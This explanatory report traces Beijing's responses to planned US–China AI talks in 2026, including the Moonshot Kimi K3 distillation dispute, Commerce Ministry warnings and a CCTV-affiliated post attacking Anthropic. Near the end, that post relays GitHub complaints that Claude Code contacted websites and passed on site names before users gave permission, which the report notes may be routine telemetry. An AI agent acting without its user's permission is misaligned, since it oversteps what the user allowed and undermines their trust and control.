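# Beijing's responses to the planned US–China AI talks, July–September 2026

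## What the two governments had agreed, and who speaks for Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a series of government-to-government talks on artificial intelligence when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese officials and state media commented often on the talks before they first convened, and three responses became the best known. In July, after Reuters reported that the talks would begin in September, the foreign ministry said that China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. In August, state media accused Washington of disguising its rivalry with China as concern for safety. In September, after three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale, the Commerce Ministry, which handles China's trade disputes and announces its trade retaliation, offered talks but also threatened to retaliate.

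The copying in question is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at lower cost. Suppose a company wants a model that solves physics problems. It sends a hundred thousand problems to a stronger model, saves the worked solutions, and trains its own smaller model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's internals. Developers routinely distill models they own. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, a complaint Washington had put in writing before the summit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" in which the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China.

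The exchanges also refer repeatedly to frontier models and open-weight models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In May 2026 the term covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) gives a Chinese example from summer 2026, Kimi K3, by the start-up Moonshot AI.

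### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, the previous November that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House (2024), Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for Beijing. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

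Each side used the meeting to complain about the other. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the ministry's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), the Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI sector and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported the same tension a day later, based on the two summaries. Both delegations accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but they agreed on little else. Geopolitechs reported "no agreement or material outcome".

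*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that little followed because Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy people who wanted export controls lifted. Singer works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His account is widely shared, but the delegation lists only partly support it. Several of the Chinese ministries represented had technical responsibilities, and the two Americans in charge were a security official and a diplomat. His point about Beijing's motive is better supported, since Beijing's own short summary included a protest against American restrictions.

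In November 2024 Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which many observers took as a sign that the AI channel might grow. Then Trump returned to office, and as the Fudan analysts recount, the second round never reached the agenda. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, observed in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that the two leading AI powers had gone two years without a formal dialogue. The change of administration explains why the talks stopped after Geneva, but Singer's diagnosis better explains why the first meeting had so little substance.

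### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the main written accounts of the visit do not mention AI. The official summary of the leaders' talks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), lists trade, health, tourism and law enforcement among the fields for more cooperation. The ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) records Wang's long account of the results the next day. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and two new bilateral boards on trade and investment. Public knowledge of the AI agreement therefore comes from officials' remarks.

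On the Chinese side, the remarks came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, reported that Guo said on 18 May that China was ready to "fully and accurately implement the important consensus" of the two heads of state. Beijing uses this term for everything the two presidents agreed, and Chinese ministries cite it as the basis for whatever they do next. Guo was answering a question about the White House's list of results, and so said nothing specific about AI. A reporter from CCTV, the state broadcaster, asked about AI the following day. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo replied that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". His only other point was that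 the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Guo, too, spoke of launching a dialogue, whereas the Fudan analysts write of resuming the one begun in Geneva, and his wording leaves it unclear whether anything from 2024 carried over.

American officials said more but were less consistent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the firmest commitment. On 14 May he told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep malicious non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported for Reuters. Such misuse was a pressing concern that spring, as Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious security flaws in widely used software and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Trump was vaguer on the flight home. In a transcript from Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters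 On Board Air Force One* (2026), he said that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Asked whether that meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said "Could be, yeah." Two weeks later Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described a still weaker agreement, which was to keep discussing whether the two countries should set guardrails together at all (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026).

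Bessent announced a protocol, Trump thought cooperation was likely, and Hegseth spoke of more discussion. Their statements and Guo's answer agree only that the governments would talk. Bessent wanted the talks to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, a purpose that appears in neither Guo's answers nor Wang's briefing. It would also be hard to pursue with China, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot cut off their access as it could by closing a customer's account.

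Bessent also told CNBC that Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be discussions if China were leading. He said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan analysts disputed the size of the lead, citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer, so it is weak evidence of how well a model could hack a bank. Bessent's remark about the rules mattered more for the diplomacy. China had said in Geneva that global rules were the UN's business, and the American most closely associated with the new talks was describing them as a way to export American rules.

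Neither government had published an agenda or announced a date, though Trump expected Xi at the White House around 24 or 26 September, which gave officials an obvious date to work towards. The level of the talks was also uncertain. The Fudan analysts assumed that Bessent would represent the United States, partly because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had given up that post in March. It was also unclear whether the talks would cover American chip controls, Beijing's main grievance in Geneva. Trump told the reporters on his plane that Nvidia's H200 chip "didn't come up" with Xi, then said a few sentences later that it did. On 11 July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had still released few details.

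### Beijing's position before a date was set

Because so little had been settled, Beijing had room to say what it thought the talks were for. The first considered statement came on 1 June in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Most of the commentary, *推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域* (2026), follows its title, which translates roughly as "Make AI a new frontier of China–US cooperation". It presents joint work on AI as a way of carrying out the leaders' consensus, notes that each country co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN, and lists American companies doing business with Chinese AI developers. It also mentions a Fox News host who bought a sausage from a robot in a Beijing shop.

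Near its end, the commentary complains that some people in the United States see AI as a zero-sum contest and have put up barriers to cooperation: investment restrictions, export controls on chips, and limits on cloud computing. It says the world does not want an "AI Iron Curtain" or a scramble to fence off AI as private territory. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) called the commentary one of Beijing's clearest accounts yet of where AI fits in relations with Washington. The consultancy Trivium China gave a harder reading in its headline, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

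"Conditions" is too strong for the Chinese text. The commentary describes the American controls as practical obstacles to cooperation and expresses hope that Washington will meet China halfway, but it does not make lifting them a condition of attending. Still, Trivium was right about the emphasis. The commentary mentions risk only in a few general phrases and does not mention terrorists, cyberattacks or dangerous models. One part of Beijing's position had changed very little in two years, despite a new American president. The sentence on China's willingness to work with the international community, "including the US side", towards a widely accepted framework for AI governance repeats the ministry's 2024 Geneva summary almost word for word.

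The tone had sharpened by 25 June, when People's Daily Online (2026), the newspaper's website, complained that American institutions, technology companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite what the presidents had agreed. Its examples included a paid influencer campaign by an American lobby group, a bill in Congress to restrict research ties, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had obtained its data illegally. The website did not examine whether Anthropic's accusation was true. In what would become a familiar approach, it used the leaders' consensus as a standard for criticising American conduct, including that of private companies that had agreed to nothing in Beijing. One of the scholars quoted, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, suggested that the two countries begin with cooperation in "non-sensitive areas", which would hardly include the models that worried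 Bessent.

Xi himself spoke on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never before attended in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). He began his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. He then made four observations, which *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (Daily News, Botswana, 2026) summarised. The first favoured openness, including open-source development. The second was that countries should be more aware of the risks and ensure that AI is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. Xi also called for helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity to prevent "new historical injustices".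 The China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese state media, found this line still in prominent use in the Chinese press months later.

The remark on human control is the part of the speech most relevant to the dialogue. In Lima, Xi had accepted human control over one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and in Shanghai he applied the principle to AI in general. Washington could easily agree to that broader principle, but agreement would not settle the questions Singer wanted the talks to start with, which were how to test a model for dangerous abilities and what a government should do about one that fails.

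Xi's speech accompanied the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. Wang Yi signed for China, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more countries joined soon after, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American, with some from Europe. The United States is not a member. The organization had not yet settled its leadership.

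The new body is a little at odds with China's insistence on the UN. Its founding agreement invokes the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the body is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) pointed out. Beijing therefore entered the bilateral talks with its own forum, where it could discuss rules for AI without Washington.

### How much weight each voice carries

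These statements came from a president, a spokesperson, a newspaper and a website, and they do not commit the government equally, though foreign reports tend to attribute all of them to "China" or "Beijing". Xi's own words carry the most authority because every ministry must work within them, so officials are careful to tie what they say to the leaders' consensus.

A foreign ministry spokesperson's answer is the government's position on the day. The ministry prepares its lines in advance and publishes the exchange afterwards in Chinese and English. When a state outlet asks the question, as CCTV did on 19 May, the ministry has usually wanted it asked. But a spokesperson mostly restates policy, often in stock phrases, and the ministry doesn't control tariffs or export licences. Spokespeople also issue flat denials, as Guo did at the same press conference when he called a *Financial Times* report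 about Xi's remarks on Vladimir Putin "completely false". These answers are authoritative on what Beijing wants on the record, but they aren't necessarily accurate.

The Commerce Ministry often issues written answers to questions from unnamed reporters, so officials have had time to consider the wording. More importantly, the ministry can act on what it writes, because it administers export controls, opens trade investigations and can blacklist foreign companies. A threat of countermeasures, Beijing's word for retaliation against another state's sanctions or restrictions, therefore deserves more attention when it comes from the Commerce Ministry than when it comes from the foreign ministry. If the Commerce Ministry follows through on a threat, it normally issues a separate formal announcement that names the measure and the date it takes effect.

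In party media, institutional bylines carry more weight than named authors, which might surprise a Western reader. Editorials and articles credited to the paper's "commentator" rank highest in *People's Daily*, followed by pieces under collective pen names. The best-known pen name, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice of China". Another, Huan Yu Ping (2026), sounds like "comment on the world" and was used for a 14 July preview of the Shanghai conference that attacked zero-sum thinking. An article by a named scholar ranks lower because the paper can treat it as one person's opinion, and a website feature built on interviews, like the one of 25 June, ranks lower still. All of these are good evidence of which arguments the party wants in circulation, but none of them obliges a ministry to do anything.

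Social media accounts with official connections come last. The most relevant here is Yuyuan Tantian, which is affiliated with CCTV. Beijing can easily disown its posts, so the account is useful for trying out a warning or releasing information before a ministry is ready to confirm it. Foreign analysts watch it because it has been right before. On 1 May 2025, during the tariff war, it reported that Washington had approached Beijing for talks through several channels. The next day, the Commerce Ministry said it was evaluating American requests to negotiate. A post like that is a reason to look out for an official statement, but it doesn't carry the same authority.

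## July: the foreign ministry's assent and the Commerce Ministry's warning

On 21 July 2026 Reuters reported that the AI dialogue would begin in September. Over the next six days American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of copying an American model. China's foreign ministry gave a short, friendly reply on 24 July, and its Commerce Ministry published a longer and much angrier one on 27 July.

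### The Reuters report and Bessent's "watermarks"

The Reuters story, which also ran as AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), cited five anonymous sources. It said the talks would probably come before Xi's planned visit to the United States on 24 September. Four of the sources said Bessent would lead the American side, as the Fudan analysts had assumed. The governments were still working out the dates, agenda, location and other participants. In May Bessent had said that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, so a September start would be later than he had suggested.

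One anonymous source said officials in Beijing would deliberate for another month before deciding which ministries to send. The source also said China wanted real engagement and technical discussion from the Americans, not political talks. That is almost the reverse of Singer's account of Geneva, in which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. The source's description flatters China, and it comes from only one person. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities were Anthropic's Mythos, American control over the release of future frontier models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Engineers could usefully discuss the first two, but the third is a trade grievance.

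The two governments shared one worry, the misuse of powerful AI models. Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models, as concern grew about how Mythos could help hackers. Such limits would do more to further Bessent's aim of keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists than anything either side had said in public. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected much less from a first meeting. He thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

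When Fox Business asked Bessent about the meeting the same day, he did not directly confirm it and talked about intellectual property instead. He said the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", called this unacceptable, and said the government would look into it "in the coming days or weeks".

Strictly speaking, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately builds into a model's output. The model uses certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader wouldn't notice, but a program given the pattern can detect it in a long enough text. If another company trains a model on a lot of watermarked text, the new model may reproduce some of the pattern. Bessent named no model and did not describe the marks, so he may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT. Neither kind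 of trace would prove theft, because American models have written a good deal of the text now on the web, and a developer that collects web pages picks it up without misusing anyone's service.

If the administration found that foreign models were stealing from American companies, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) noted that such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model makers. They would also end a period of restraint in which, according to Reuters, Washington had kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies off a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A day before the interview, Axios had reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese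 open-source models. Officials distanced themselves from that report, but it alarmed many American companies that used the models.

Beijing's first reaction came through the press. On 22 July *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under *People's Daily*, published *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). It quoted Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, who accused some American politicians of "a technological hegemony mindset". Zhou works at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, the Commerce Ministry's research institute. The ministry itself made the same charge five days later. At the foreign ministry's briefing on 22 July, nobody asked about the talks. According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (2026), Reuters asked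 a question about remarks by Australia's foreign minister.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest released by any Chinese developer, and it did well at coding and reasoning. Zhang Ying, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), called it the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a leading programming leaderboard.

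Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company in a post on X on Wednesday 22 July. He must have posted it by mid-afternoon in Washington, because *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) was online at 3.32 on Thursday morning in Hong Kong. *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), from the Chinese-Canadian news site 华侨网, puts the post in the evening.

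Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between several access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls keep from China, and had used such systems in Thailand, probably to train its models. Most headlines left out the server allegation, but Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, gave it equal weight and described the government as investigating both allegations.

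Reports also vary on how firm the first charge was. *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026), the Reuters account on AsiaOne, reports that Kratsios said the government had information indicating distillation. Chow wrote that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Other officials were less careful. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Bessent then made his threat more specific, writing on X that "Open source is not open season on American IP" and that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which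 Washington used against Huawei from 2019. Being added to it could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services.

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The most detailed public evidence against the company dates from February, when Anthropic said it could link more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Anthropic described hundreds of fraudulent accounts that targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. This evidence makes Kratsios's account of Moonshot's methods more believable, but it doesn't show what the company did with Fable 5 five months later.

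### Lin Jian's answers

AFP asked the foreign ministry to comment on the accusation on Thursday 23 July. Spokesperson Lin Jian credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and to its vision of "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". He also said that China opposes "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues". He does not name Moonshot or the United States, or deny the copying, in the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

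Later that day, Washington time, Trump said, "President Xi is coming over on September 24" (Asia Times, 2026). He added that the two of them had discussed AI in Beijing and would discuss it again. He called AI "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen" and said that whoever won the race was "probably going to win". Asia Times took this as confirmation of the Reuters report, but Trump was describing his own talks with Xi. Reuters had reported on a separate meeting of officials, which Bessent would lead.

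The difference matters for interpreting Lin's reply on Friday 24 July, because he was asked about Trump's remark. Reuters asked him to confirm that the two leaders would discuss AI and to say whether it was on the agenda for their meeting. In the official English transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2026* (2026), his whole reply is two sentences. He said that diplomacy between the two heads of state "plays an irreplaceable role" in guiding the relationship. He added that China "stands ready to work with the U.S." on what the presidents had agreed about AI.

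The first sentence is a stock line, and it fits the occasion. Trump had presented AI as a subject for the two presidents, and Lin agreed that the presidents set the direction. In the second sentence, Lin said China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus. The Chinese text, which Xinhua carried that afternoon, has *gongshi*, the usual word for "consensus". Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) translated it that way, while the ministry's own transcript has "common understandings". The difference is not significant, since the ministry had used the same English phrase in the title of Wang Yi's briefing in May.

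The Chinese and English versions of the statement place the reference to AI differently. The Chinese attaches "in the field of AI" to the verb, so that China is willing, in the field of AI, to implement the two presidents' important consensus, while the English attaches it to the noun, and Lin speaks of "common understandings between the two presidents on AI". An English reader would conclude that Trump and Xi had agreed a set of points about AI. The Chinese sentence would still make sense if they had only agreed to improve relations and AI was one area in which to show it. As neither government had published any such points, the Chinese wording is closer to what was publicly known. One phrase in a translation is limited evidence, but anyone who quotes the English to show that there was a detailed agreement is relying on the translator's choice of words.

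Lin did not confirm any of what Reuters had asked about. He gave no date, agenda or delegation, and he did not use the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". He also did not mention a dialogue, though his colleague Guo had announced one in May. By July, newspapers around the world were reporting the month planned for that dialogue, but the ministry was saying less about it than it had in May.

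There are innocent reasons for this. Beijing usually announces Xi's foreign trips only shortly before he leaves, so Lin could hardly discuss the agenda of an unannounced visit. Beijing also had not settled its delegation. Later in the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked about a trip to Washington by Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister. Bloomberg had reported that Ma went partly to get clarity on the "AI working group", so that Beijing could choose a team to suit the agenda. Lin referred the reporter to the official summary of Ma's visit, added that AI "is on the highest agenda in today's world" and repeated that China was ready to act on the common understandings. He did not dispute Bloomberg's account, which fits what the Reuters source had said about Beijing not having decided which officials to send. Beijing seems to have been waiting for Washington to say what the talks were about.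 That would make sense if it wanted technical talks, because it would need to know the subject before choosing engineers.

In the rest of the briefing, the ministry seemed to be avoiding a quarrel. New American tariffs took effect that day on 60 trading partners, with a rate of 12.5 percent for China. Lin said China opposed all unilateral tariffs. When Bloomberg asked whether Beijing planned countermeasures, he replied, "I just made clear China's position."

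### The Commerce Ministry's statement

State media were less restrained. According to Asia Times, a *Global Times* commentary on 26 July said that Chinese open-source models had become strong enough to alarm America's leading laboratories, and that "the United States' panic makes sense". Other Chinese commentators likewise said Washington wanted the talks because it was afraid of falling behind. Bessent had said in May that China was willing to talk because America was ahead.

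The Commerce Ministry issued its statement on Monday 27 July as a written answer to a question, and Xinhua posted the full Chinese text at 6.31 that evening. The question mentioned "some senior American officials" who planned to investigate Chinese companies for distillation and might sanction them for stealing intellectual property. In its answer, the ministry did not name the officials, Moonshot, K3 or Anthropic. It began with Lin's line from 23 July about politicising trade and technology, but named "the US side" as the offender, which Lin had not done.

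According to the statement, the American threats lack a factual basis, have no support in law and apply a double standard, and are therefore typical "AI hegemonism", in the Reuters translation. Hegemonism, *baquan zhuyi*, is an old term in Chinese diplomacy for a great power forcing its will on others. Saying that an accusation lacks a factual basis is a little weaker than saying that no Chinese company did what is alleged. The statement does not mention the GB300 chips or the servers in Thailand.

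The legal point has some independent support. Shen reported that several AI experts who objected to Kratsios's post said nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, "theft" may be the wrong word for collecting it. But Anthropic had also complained of fraudulent accounts, which could involve fraud and breach of contract whether or not copyright protects the text. American officials say they are concerned about large-scale covert extraction and do not object to ordinary distillation. The ministry did not discuss that distinction.

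The ministry's main factual argument is that the Americans ignore how close together the Chinese and American models came out. The ministry gave no dates, but others had cited them in that week's debate. According to 华侨网, public access to Fable resumed on 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had made the point sarcastically on X, putting K3's launch a day earlier: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that distillation alone could not produce a model of K3's class in that time. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, thought two weeks was too short to distill so much data, finish the training and release the result.

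This is a good argument against Kratsios's claim in its simplest form. A model of 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 before 1 July. But access to Fable *resumed* on that date, so some users had it earlier and Xian's count starts too late. Training also happens in stages. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, then spends a much shorter period teaching it to follow instructions, write code and reason through problems. Distillation is especially useful in the later stage, when a company with a nearly finished model could add a stronger model's answers in days. Lambert's objection to distillation *alone* is consistent with that. The dates are also irrelevant to earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have used months before. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability, and Kratsios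 offered nothing to overcome that difficulty, but they don't rule out that Moonshot used distillation.

The ministry's general version of the argument is weaker. If Chinese models regularly appear soon after American ones, the Chinese companies may be working independently at the same pace, or they may be copying quickly. The ministry added that some Chinese models already lead, for example in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. K3's place on the programming leaderboard supports this for coding. But a model that leads in one field may still have been distilled, because a developer can start from a competitor's answers and improve on them with further training.

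The charge of a double standard rests on one sentence, in which the ministry wrote that many American companies had distilled Chinese models in their own research and training. It introduced the claim with *ju liaojie* ("it is understood that"), a phrase that lets officials make a claim without giving a source, and it named no company. Even if the claim is true, the two cases are not quite alike. Developers that publish their models' weights usually license others to build on them, while Anthropic sells access to Claude through accounts, on terms that forbid customers to use it to train competing models.

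### The startups' letter

Finally, the ministry wrote that many American companies publicly opposed Washington's threats of sanctions. It added that nearly 200 American startups had urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, because this would make American companies less competitive.

The letter is real. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for startups, sent it on Wednesday 22 July to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. 华侨网 lists Kratsios among the recipients, so he was sent the letter on the day he accused Moonshot. Zhang counts 179 signatories, close to the ministry's figure. The two best-known signatories do not quite fit the description "American startups", since Y Combinator invests in startups and Proton is a Swiss privacy company.

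The founders argued that American leadership needed world-class American open-weight models and continued access for American developers to the open models already in circulation. They wrote that a ban would handicap startups at home without stopping the Chinese models from spreading elsewhere. Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, asked for a "scalpel rather than sledgehammer". *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic. Suhail Doshi, the founder of an AI infrastructure company, made a similar prediction about firms that would have to switch to expensive closed models.

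They had good reason to worry, though estimates of how much American companies depend on Chinese models vary. 华侨网 cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In that data, Chinese models handled nearly 60 percent of the text that American companies processed. Zhang gives a peak of 46 percent. OpenRouter's customers compare models and prices, so Chinese models probably have a higher share there than across American business as a whole.

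The ministry's sentence about the startups is therefore accurate, but the sentence before it is misleading, and a reader of the statement would think that 200 American companies had taken Beijing's side on distillation. The founders were responding to reports of a ban on *American use* of Chinese models, not defending Moonshot against a charge of theft. Godfrey's scalpel approach could easily include sanctions on a company that the government had shown to be guilty. Financial sanctions on Moonshot would overlap a little with a ban on use, because they could scare away its American customers.

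State media had already presented the letter in a similar way. Early on 24 July 环球网, the website of the Chinese-language *Global Times*, ran a long article, *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026), based partly on *Politico*'s reporting. It described the founders' demands correctly, including their call for targeted safeguards, which the Commerce Ministry left out. It then put the letter next to Kratsios's accusation and Lin's reply, so that all three seemed part of one argument about how America should treat Chinese AI.

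The ministry also cited "some large American multinationals", which it said consider distillation a widely used technique and want American companies to be allowed to use Chinese open-source models. It probably meant Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July. Zhang reports that 25 organisations signed it at first, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and that 133 had signed by 28 July. OpenAI joined late and Anthropic had not signed. The letter does defend distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. However, the next lines in the copy Microsoft published state that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", a view Bessent could also endorse, and ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

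Fortune described the letter as a call for policymakers to promote open-weight models as key to keeping America's technological lead. The ministry may have based its claim about access to Chinese models on remarks by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told Axios on 21 July that the Chinese models were excellent and that good open models ought to be used. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, whoever trained them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) questioned how far commercial interest explained the industry's support.

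### The threat and the call for dialogue

The warning comes in the final paragraph, where the ministry wrote that China will take "all necessary measures" to protect its rights against any action that causes "substantive harm to Chinese interests". Reuters reported this as a threat of countermeasures. That is a fair reading, but the Chinese text does not contain *fanzhi*, the word Beijing uses for countermeasures, and it specifies no measure, target or deadline. The warning also applies only if the United States acts. Threats and accusations would not trigger it, and neither, arguably, would an investigation that ended without penalties. The ministry would be under pressure to respond if Washington put Moonshot on the Entity List, but until then it had promised nothing. The warning still went clearly further than Lin's answer on tariffs three days earlier, and it came from the ministry with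 the power to retaliate.

On Monday, immediately after threatening retaliation, the Commerce Ministry said it hoped the United States would "earnestly" implement the leaders' consensus, meet China halfway, and strengthen "dialogue and communication" on AI. Lin had avoided the word "dialogue" on Friday. He had also said China was willing to carry out the consensus, while the ministry presented the United States as failing to do so, much as the *People's Daily* website had in June. The ministry urged Washington to stop smearing Chinese companies but did not make the talks conditional on this.

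Moonshot published K3's full weights the same day, so developers, including American ones, could download them. Sanctions could still damage the company, but they could not remove any copies already downloaded.

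## August: state media say Washington confuses safety with rivalry

On Sunday 30 August 2026, less than four weeks before Xi was due in the United States, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic titled *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The article argues that Washington passes off its competition with China as a question of safety, and ends with terms for the AI dialogue.

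Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) covered the post for foreign readers the next day. The headline overstates the standing of an affiliated account, but the post did give more detail than either ministry had in July about what Washington should do before the talks. Neither government had yet announced a date for them.

### The charges against Anthropic

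The writers start with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's hopes that powerful AI will cure most diseases, double human lifespans and end poverty. They ask how a company so sure that it is saving humanity became a byword for surveillance and hegemony. They answer that people who believe they are serving humanity's highest ideals won't worry much about collecting some extra data or getting round a user's consent.

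Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, an AI agent that writes, runs and corrects software on a developer's own computer. The post says 39 percent of developers worldwide used it at work between May and July. It draws on complaints from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. In January one developer noticed that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds, and got no real explanation from Anthropic. Others reported that it passed on the names of websites it was about to visit before the user had given permission. The post doesn't link to these complaints, so readers can't easily check them. Traffic of that kind may also be routine usage reporting.

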